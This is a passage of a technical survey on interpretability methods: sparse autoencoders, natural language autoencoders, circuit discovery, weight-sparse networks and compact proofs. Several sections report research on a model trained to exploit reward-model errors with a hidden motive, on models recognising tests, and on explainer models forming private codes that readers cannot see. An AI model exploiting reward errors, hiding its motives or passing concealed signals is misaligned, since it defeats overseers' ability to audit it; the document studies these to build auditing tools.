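The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. In the second, $\mathcal{S}$ penalises codes with many active entries, commonly through the sum of the absolute values in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Some SAEs instead keep only the $K$ largest entries. The rate is the number of active entries and the distortion is the squared error, both averaged over many activations. This makes the problem closer to Shannon's than explaining one fixed picture is.

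Some of an SAE's distortion can come from its encoder rather than its dictionary. In the example of three colours stored in two dimensions, suppose the dictionary holds the three colour directions and the encoder is the ReLU check that recovers any single colour exactly. When red and green are both present, the encoder produces the code 0.5, 0.5, 0, which rebuilds the activation at half its length and leaves a squared error of 0.25. The code 1, 1, 0 has the same two entries nonzero and would rebuild the activation perfectly, but this encoder doesn't produce it.

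Counting active entries leaves out the bits needed to identify them. Identifying 50 of 16,384 entries takes about 486 bits, and identifying 50 of a million takes about 782. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation would have a rate of 1 by this count and no distortion, but a person would have to learn as many entries as there are activations.

Training also leaves the entries unlabeled. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that it rewards only accurate reconstruction from a few entries, so a dictionary that nobody can interpret may score as well as one that people can. After training, a person or a language model looks at the inputs on which an entry is most active and writes a label for what they have in common. The usual test of a label is how well it predicts where the entry will be active. This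 test can't distinguish a label for what the entry represents from a label for something that merely tends to occur with it. The rate and the distortion don't depend on the labels either, so swapping the labels of two entries would change neither.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Squared error weights every component of an activation equally, though some may affect the network's output much more than others. Suppose an activation has a component of length 10 for the topic of a text and a component of length 0.1 for whether the text looks like a test. Dropping the second component adds only 0.01 to the squared error, out of a total squared length of 100.01, so the reconstruction looks nearly perfect. But if a later layer multiplies the small component by 1,000, dropping it could change the model's answer completely.

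An audit suggests that SAEs miss things that matter. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and an AI agent with an SAE had to find their common cause. The SAE had entries for individual habits, including the chocolate one, but none for the idea of reward-model errors that connected them, and it didn't reliably help the agent in any set-up.

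The training data probably explain much of this failure. The SAE was trained on general text, which rarely mentions the concept in question. In an earlier study, an SAE whose training data also included the relevant documents did help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that SAE dictionaries can have unpredictable gaps in coverage. SAEs may also miss information that a network stores non-linearly, because they rebuild each activation as a sum of fixed directions.

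### Why an efficient dictionary mixes concepts

Even a dictionary that rebuilds activations well may have polysemantic entries. Mencattini and colleagues argue that this is often the best response to the data, given that training rewards short codes. They assume that each activation is a sum of the directions of the concepts present, $x=\sum_\ell c_\ell v_\ell$, where $c_\ell$ is 1 if concept $\ell$ is present and 0 otherwise. For a dictionary with entries $d_1,\dots,d_m$, polysemanticity is then

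$$P=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Big(1-\max_\ell\cos^2(d_i,v_\ell)\Big).$$

An entry contributes 0 to the sum if it points in the direction of a single concept, and 1/2 if it lies halfway between two perpendicular concepts.

Suppose two perpendicular concepts always occur together, on half of all inputs. One dictionary has a separate entry for each concept, and another has one entry for their sum. Both rebuild every activation exactly, but on the inputs where the concepts occur, the first uses two entries and the second uses one.

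| Dictionary | Rate | Distortion | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate entries for both concepts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| one merged entry | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| an entry for only one of the concepts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A dictionary of single concepts can match the merged entry's accuracy or its rate, but not both. Mencattini and colleagues call this the rate-distortion-polysemanticity trade-off. They add a second limit to Shannon's function, so that $R^*(D_0,P_0)$ is the smallest rate at which the distortion is at most $D_0$ and the polysemanticity at most $P_0$. Lowering $P_0$ can never lower this rate, because it only rules out dictionaries. This holds without assumptions about the data, but it doesn't establish whether the rate rises at all.

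For dictionaries of single concepts, they also prove an exact law:

$$D+R=\mathbb{E}\lVert c\rVert_0$$

The right-hand side is the average number of concepts present, which is 1 in the example. If the concepts are perpendicular, have length 1, and are either present or absent, then each concept that is present adds 1 either to the rate, if the dictionary uses an entry for it, or to the squared error, if it doesn't. The first and third rows of the table therefore both add up to 1. The law doesn't hold for the merged entry because that entry accounts for two concepts but adds only 1 to the rate.

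Two concepts that always occur together are arguably one concept, since nothing in the data separates them and a reader would lose nothing by learning one name for both. Merging them matters more if one sometimes occurs alone. Suppose A and B occur together on 45% of inputs, A occurs alone on 5%, and neither occurs on the rest. Separate entries for A and B have a rate of 0.95. A dictionary with one entry for "A and B together" and another for "A alone" also rebuilds everything exactly, at a rate of only 0.5. But the "A alone" entry is inactive in nine out of ten cases where A is present, so anyone who used it to detect A would miss most of them. Mencattini and colleagues call this feature splitting.

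Merging concepts can reduce distortion even when it causes some errors. Suppose there are three concepts and the dictionary has room for two entries. A dictionary of single concepts must leave one out, say the first. We could instead merge the first concept into the second one's entry and use that entry only when both are present. This corrects an error whenever the two occur together, and causes one whenever the second occurs without the first. So the merger reduces distortion exactly when the first concept is present in more than half of the cases where the second is. Correlation between the two is neither necessary nor sufficient. If each concept is independently present 60% of the time, the merger helps. If the first two are each present on 1% of inputs and together on 0.4%, they coincide 40 times as often as chance would predict, but the merger doesn't help.

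Part of the trade-off comes from counting entries instead of bits. In the example where two concepts always occur together, the receiver learns the outcome of a fair coin flip with either dictionary, which takes one bit. More generally, under the paper's assumptions, a dictionary with an entry for every concept can produce any reconstruction that a mixed one can, so keeping concepts separate requires no extra bits. The count may still be a better measure of a reader's effort, since a person has to look at each active entry. It is also closer to what SAEs are trained to minimise.

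Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without increasing rate or distortion requires changing the training data, not just improving the architecture or optimiser. This seems too strong for real networks. The exact law assumes that concepts are either fully present or absent, but real concepts probably vary in strength. If the strengths of A and B vary independently, a merged entry can't reconstruct both, and the advantage of merging shrinks.

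They also trained small SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, with an average of about 0.6 concepts present at a time. They varied the number of active entries from one to eight, along with the weight of a penalty for mixing concepts. As expected, tightening the limit on rate, distortion or polysemanticity worsened what the SAEs could achieve on the other two. At most six directions can be perpendicular in six dimensions, so some of the 20 concepts must overlap, which breaks an assumption of the exact law. The test therefore suggests that the trade-off still holds when concepts overlap, but it doesn't check the law itself.

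### Measuring polysemanticity in real dictionaries

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so researchers use substitute measures of how interpretable a dictionary is. Mencattini and colleagues checked nine of these measures on existing SAEs for Google's Gemma models. They compared pairs in which one SAE had a lower rate with no more distortion, or less distortion at no higher rate. They reasoned that this more efficient SAE should generally be more polysemantic. Ranking the pairs at random would contradict this prediction half the time.

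| Measure | Disagreement, SAEs that keep the $K$ largest | Disagreement, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | 89% | 99% |
| Unlearning | 76% | 79% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse Probing | 35% | 71% |

AutoInterp, which has a language model judge the entries, did worst of the nine measures and was the most expensive. Mencattini and colleagues infer that none of the measures clearly tracks polysemanticity. But the theorem is about the best possible dictionary within each pair of limits, while the test compares dictionaries that people happened to train. If the more efficient SAE is also the purer one, then the other SAE wasn't the purest possible within its looser limits, which is consistent with the theorem. The audit is a good reason to distrust these measures, but it doesn't show that AutoInterp ranks the interpretability of these SAEs in the wrong order.

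### From dictionary entries to sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, avoid the labelling step by using English as the code. They work as follows:

1. The language model under study, which stays fixed throughout, reads a text. The researchers record its activation at one layer, typically about two thirds of the way through the network, and scale it to length 1.
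2. A second copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The activation takes the place of one word in this prompt. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, ends at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the verbalizer's text and outputs a vector.
4. The squared distance between this vector and the original activation is the error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to reduce it, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

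At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore start by training the verbalizer and the reconstructor on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads text snippets and describes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of these descriptions. In some early runs without this warm start, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

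The researchers report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if they are perfect. It was usually 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and it was 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished autoencoders for three Claude models.

The description has fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), and the training texts can be longer than that, so the verbalizer can't always copy out the whole input. But a description can still hold many more bits than a list of sparse features. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 500 tokens can carry about 8,300 bits, while 50 active entries from a dictionary of 16,384 take about 900 bits if we use eight bits for the strength of each. Sentences have the advantage that readers already know English, while they would have to learn the dictionary.

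### False details and useful themes

Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained together, they could develop a secret code in which the wording carries information that a reader can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering the texts before reconstruction. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly. Removing contradictory claims or condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but those changes also remove information. The results are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but they don't rule out one that depends on false statements, because paraphrasing and translation preserve what the statements claim.

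Many of the statements in the explanations are false. For example, one explanation for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often right if they were about the general theme rather than names or quotations, and if they recurred across neighbouring words rather than appearing once. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the explanations for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

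Used this way, the explanations led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Because the researchers could check the data directly, that finding doesn't depend on whether the explanations were accurate.

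Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents auditing the model with the hidden motive found the motive 12 to 15% of the time when they had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the model's training data. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. It added nothing when agents could search only the pretraining documents, where plain search worked well.

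A success rate of 15% is low, but it is a clear improvement on a hard task. The information may not have come from the activation, though. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned from the documents behind the hidden motive and might have been recalling them. The clue is useful to an auditor either way, but its source matters for the claim that the text describes the activation.

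Editing an explanation tests that claim more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet with the word "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice, ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. In another experiment, the model had seen a hint that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation made it choose odd numbers more often.

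Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the explanation captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the added vector may instead act on the model much like an instruction that even numbers lose points, since it contains whatever the researchers wrote into the explanation. The experiment would then be evidence that the activation influences the choice, but not that it represents a belief.

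A similar question arises about whether models know they are being tested. According to Anthropic, explanations suggested such awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The share tended to fall when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but point out that a state tracking whether a prompt looks artificial would behave the same way.

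### Starting from false explanations

The warm start normally teaches the verbalizer to write plausible descriptions. In a replication on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, researchers instead told Claude to write descriptions that were related to each text but false, used these for the warm start, and then trained for reconstruction as usual. For the control, Claude wrote its best guesses. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, cites the replication as evidence that training for reconstruction doesn't by itself select explanations that people can believe.

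| | Control | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained after training | 70% | 68% |
| Claims judged plausible after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged plausible after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A language model judged whether each claim was plausible given the text. Training almost closed the gap in reconstruction but not in plausibility, and it made the control's claims less plausible than they had been after the warm start.

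The researchers suggest two causes. First, a few true details may carry most of the information. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder whose warm start used only the paragraph about the ending still explained 67% of the variance. Second, the false claims may depend on the text in a predictable way. If texts about exercise reliably produce false statements about exercise books, a reconstructor can learn that those statements indicate a text about exercise.

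Training did remove text that carried no information. When the researchers added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start description, it disappeared from the verbalizer's output within 100 training steps. This fits the second suggestion, since a sentence that never varies gives the reconstructor no information, even if it is true, while a falsehood that varies with the input can be very informative.

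The experiment was small, with one fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own configuration. Even the control produced far fewer plausible claims than Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6. In a larger study from September 2026, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues examined the four autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models of up to 70 billion parameters. In all four, more than 75% of claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. They also repeated the training on three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and found that unsupported claims and writing errors became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models, so the increase may depend on the model or on how claims were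 judged.

The explanations were still informative. For the released autoencoders, another language model that read only an explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. For a text saying that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, the explanation correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave three wrong names.

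These figures probably overstate how often the explanations misdescribe the activation, because the judges compared claims only with the text so far. An explanation that mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the word would count as unsupported, even if the activation already encoded it as the upcoming rhyme. Invented names are less likely to reflect text the model was about to write.

Lek and colleagues also proposed a remedy that targets a weakness in the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is still zero and the description earns no extra reward. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up,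 "horizontal" helps the reconstructor by favoring right over up.

| Model | Training | Claims unsupported or contradicted | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | original method | 83.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | original method | 77.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | original method | 81.3% | 96.0% |
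| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 95.4% |

The share of unsupported claims fell on all three models, with little loss of information about the continuation, but most claims were still unsupported. The new reward still measures only how well the text helps recover the activation.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld give the general reason why such rewards fall short. Reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. But the text can do this without describing the activation correctly, just as a house number identifies a house without describing it.

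Denamganaï turns this into a short proof. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $A$ the reconstructor and $s$ any rule that swaps texts one for one, such as exchanging "dog" and "cat" everywhere. Suppose we apply $s$ to everything the verbalizer writes, and undo it before the reconstructor reads the text. The rebuilt activation is then the same as before:

$$(A\circ s^{-1})\circ(s\circ V)=A\circ V$$

Every measure of reconstruction therefore stays the same, although a person who reads the new texts will mistake dogs for cats. Good reconstruction does not show that a description is true. The same argument applies to swapping the labels in an SAE's dictionary. Shannon's theory allows such swaps because the sender and receiver can agree on any code. But an explanation has to work for a reader who takes the words in their ordinary sense and had no part in choosing the code.

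The proof shows only that a private code is possible. The warm start and the penalty on changes of style both push the verbalizer towards ordinary English, so training is unlikely to exchange dogs and cats. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for private codes by training autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes whose true content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on some false statements. A new reconstructor, trained separately from the verbalizer, relied much less on the false statements but still relied on the true ones, so the false statements had acted as signals that worked only between the original pair.

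Dingeto found a different problem in Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The test isn't very sensitive, since in a control it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7%, which is still small. Paraphrasing the text did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. So the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the general subject, and the verbalizer is barely penalized for a false detail.

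In an informal experiment in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a reconstructor ordinary English labels for SAE entries and compared the vectors it produced with the entries themselves. They almost always matched very poorly. This could mean that the reconstructor doesn't read English as people do, but it may only reflect that the reconstructor was trained on descriptions of whole activations rather than single entries. The verbalizer did better at the reverse task, writing passable labels for some entries.

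A fairer test of an explanation is whether it lets a reader tell true statements from false ones. Denamganaï prepared a true statement about each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, along with false versions that changed one or two details. A language model then tried to pick the true statement. The score is 0% if the evidence helps no more than evidence from an unrelated conversation, and 100% if the choice is always right. The score was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when the evidence was the explanation, and between 92 and 100% when it was the conversation itself. In another test on Qwen, automated readers given the explanation or the activation scored between 58 and 74% at telling which conversation a statement was about. The explanations were much more useful for identifying the conversation than for determining what was said in it.

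Anyone who can read the conversation can check such details without an explanation, so explanations would be more valuable for facts that the conversation doesn't reveal. In another test, some prompts contained a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question, and readers had to say whether the hint had caused the model's answer. Denamganaï determined whether it had by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, could detect the hint's influence in both models. But the explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers who relied on them recovered little information about its influence.

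## Explaining the computation with circuits, parameter parts and proofs

Even a perfect description of an activation doesn't explain how the network computed it or what the next layer does with it. Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes the activations at two neighbouring layers with 50 active entries each. Both descriptions are short, but each entry in the second may depend on all 50 in the first, which leaves up to 2,500 connections to explain. The effect of each connection can also vary with the others. Leo Gao's post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* makes the same point, that having few active entries doesn't guarantee few interactions between them.

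*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured such interactions in a small model that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with one code for many layers. At a typical neuron, the most influential dictionary entry supplied 30% of the total input. Keeping just that entry at each neuron of one layer preserved 10% of the reconstruction's benefit. Penalising interactions during training raised that share to 63%.

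A code can also misrepresent the steps of a computation. Suppose A switches on B, and B switches on C. A dictionary that predicts C directly from A gets every activation right but wrongly implies that C would stay on if someone switched B off. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found this error in a toy network whose workings were known. The transcoders, sparse codes that predict the outputs of later layers, turned chains of several steps into sums of single steps. An account of the computation therefore has to predict what happens when someone interferes with the network.

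### Testing a circuit

A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. To test this, researchers remove everything else, usually by fixing it at zero or at its average value, and run what is left. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

$$F(C)=\frac{M(C)}{M(N)},$$

where $M$ measures the behaviour, for example by how much more probability goes to right answers than to wrong ones. A good circuit should pass three tests:

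- **Faithfulness.** The circuit alone behaves like the whole network.
- **Completeness.** The circuit contains everything the network uses for the behaviour.
- **Minimality.** Every part of the circuit contributes to the behaviour.

A common way to check whether a circuit is complete is to remove it and see whether the rest of the network fails. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes this as a test of necessity.

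The small network for "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or ($x_3$ and $x_4$)" shows why one test isn't enough. It has a neuron $a$ for the first pair and a neuron $c$ for the second. When all four inputs are on, $a$ is a faithful circuit, because keeping only $a$ preserves the output, but it isn't complete, because removing $a$ doesn't change the output. The same was true of the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. The circuit with both neurons is complete, but it looks redundant because removing either one alone doesn't change the output. A sensible test of minimality therefore also checks whether a part matters once other parts are removed. Over all 16 possible inputs, $a$ alone gives the wrong output for three.

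Larger circuits usually recover more of the behaviour. Plotting this relationship gives a rate-distortion curve, where the rate is the number of edges (connections) kept and the distortion is the shortfall in faithfulness. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared these curves for a standard language model and one trained to withstand adversarial inputs. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

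| Behaviour recovered | Edges, standard model | Edges, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Halving the distortion from 10% to 5% quadrupled the size of the standard model's circuit. But at 70% the standard model needed fewer edges than the other model, and at 80 to 85% the two were level. So which model has the simpler circuit depends on how much error we accept.

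Benchmarks often reduce the curve to a single number, which can hide the part that matters most to someone who needs an accurate account. *MIB* (2025) uses two such numbers. The area under the curve rewards performance at many sizes, and the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness penalises any departure from the network's behaviour. In the comparison above, the standard model scored better on area under the curve (0.87 against 0.60), although its circuit was eight times as large at 95%.

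The curve also depends on how we count. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the benchmark counts half of a component's neurons as half of its outgoing edges. The choice of parts matters too, though Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. As with relevant sets, a search can miss the smallest circuit.

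### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained new networks with very few connections instead of searching for better circuits in existing ones. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept during the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

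Researchers measured circuit size on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They kept the nodes (single neurons or channels) in the circuit and fixed the others at their average activation. They counted the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes and averaged this count over the tasks. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

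Some circuits were small enough to read in full. One decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first neuron to find the mark.
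3. It copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal and lead the model to close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the complete model and found that it did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a high faithfulness score, because the explanation predicted an error that nobody had used to find the circuit.

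Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. In a model of fixed size, removing more weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both. However, a wider model needs more bits to record where its nonzero weights are, because they can sit in more places. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the positions takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, which a count of edges leaves out.

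Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect these models to match the best dense ones. They therefore trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple maps, called bridges, between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. They call the bridge results preliminary, and these cover only two tasks.

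### Small circuits that mislead

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. But the search could also find circuits for behaviour the model didn't have. In one test, the "correct" word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this nonsense task right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

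A further test used sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The search used only sentences in which the two people were of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed either by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name or by choosing the one that didn't match the second. The full model also chose correctly in 81% of sentences in which both people were of the same sex, so it can't have relied on the second method. Yet many of the 77 circuits that passed the accuracy threshold got nearly all of those same-sex sentences wrong.

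Part of the reason is that a search that removes thousands of nodes can select removals whose effects happen to cancel, or leave nodes that take on a new role once their neighbours are gone. Drori concludes that researchers shouldn't aim only for smaller circuits with lower task loss. This criticism applies to the search, not to weight-sparse training itself. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, which is harsher than setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail stricter tests.

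*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether a single weight has an explanation that holds across all kinds of text, instead of looking for task-specific circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights did in sparse models, but not in dense ones.

### Splitting up the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the weights of an ordinary dense network into parts. Each part is a rank-one matrix, which responds to one direction in the input activation and writes to one direction in the output. The parts of each weight matrix add up to the original matrix.

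The same matrix can be split into parts in many ways. For example, a matrix that passes on two numbers unchanged can be split into one part that copies the first number and another that copies the second. It can also be split into one part that replaces both numbers with their average and another that adds each number's difference from the average. Both splits reproduce the matrix exactly. But if only one of the two numbers is ever nonzero at a time, the first split needs only one part for each input, while the second needs both. The method looks for splits like the first.

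To find them, a second network estimates how important each part is for each position in a text, from 0 to 1. A part with importance $g$ may then be multiplied by anything between $g$ and 1, and the output should hardly change. Training minimises five losses together:

- the change in output when unimportant parts shrink by random amounts
- the change in output when an adversary chooses the most damaging amounts
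- the total importance of the parts, so that each input uses few of them
- an extra penalty on parts that many inputs use, which discourages combining unrelated mechanisms
- the difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts

The adversary guards against the kind of cancellation that can distort the results of a circuit search. Without it, the method could produce a separate part for every training example, mark that part as important only for that example, and reproduce every output without describing anything in the network. Such parts would interfere with one another as soon as someone restored a few of the supposedly unimportant ones.

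Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method found about 10,000 parts that the model uses, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts in place. The last column shows what share of its original training the model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

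| Parts in place | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| all parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| unimportant parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

About 2% of the parts at each position are enough to predict as well as the model did 12% of the way through training. This large reduction applies to only one position at a time. Each part consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so all 10,000 together take between 15 and 38 million, compared with about 28 million for the weights they describe. The method shortens the explanation of each output, but the description of the whole network gets little shorter, if at all.

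The parts also gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders did under their usual training. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested both on the same objectives.

The adversary could still change the output completely by removing only parts classed as unimportant. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that total resistance isn't desirable, since a determined adversary can exploit random noise in parts that really are idle. They don't know how much resistance is enough.

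In one case study, the main pathway the model used to close an angle bracket had 14 parts. Removing two of them cut the probability of the right bracket from 55% to 5%. But the diagram of this pathway shows only how strongly one part influences another, so nobody could calculate the output from it. For example, if two parts feed into a neuron, a list of the parts in use doesn't show whether the neuron needs both or only one.

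Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, but their losses shorten the description of the parameters it uses. They acknowledge that this description's length is "merely a proxy measure", and say that no principled, general measure of a part's computational simplicity exists.

### Proof length as the rate

Tests on examples can't rule out failures on other inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) therefore use an account of a network's mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy across all inputs. In rate-distortion terms, the rate is the length of the proof, which they approximate by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. The distortion is the gap between the accuracy they can prove and the true accuracy.

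Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. They attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the list 12, 40, 7, 37, the 40 therefore gets about 41 times as much attention as the 37, and the network outputs 40.

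The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible lists. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the network is right on lists made up only of 40, 37 and 12, and on those made up only of 40, 37 and 7, then it is also right on the mixed list. The proof needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the calculation with simple approximations and allow for the worst possible error. Altogether, Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these:

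| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| check every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| use the whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| also approximate a minor path, with careful error bounds | 2 million | 63.3% |
| the same approximation, with crude error bounds | 2 million | 0.0003% |

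The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, yet the accuracy it establishes is less than five percentage points lower, because it relies on a regularity in how the network works. The accuracy that the shortest proofs could establish also depended on how faithfully the explanation described the network. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. Across the 151 networks, these proofs tended to give better bounds for networks where this was closer to true.

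Compact proofs have an important advantage over circuit scores, which can be excellent even when the circuit is misleading. The checking program has to give a valid lower bound on the network's accuracy whatever explanation it receives, so a false explanation can only produce a weak bound.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to a proof is the part of a network that nobody can explain. Errors often cancel in practice, but a proof can't assume that they will. For example, a hundred errors of plus or minus 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but if the signs are unknown, a proof has to allow for 100.

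Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* bounds the error at layer $l$ of a network by

$$\varepsilon_l \le K\varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{new error at layer } l,$$

where $K$ limits how much a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If $K$ is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, which is about a thousand times the error from one layer. The true error might be tiny. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in a network with a single layer. When they approximated each of the matrices behind the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the proof became worthless.

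Later papers extended the approach to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division. It explains their neurons as approximating an integral, and aims to bound the error in about as many steps as the network has parameters, rather than repeating that many steps for every input.

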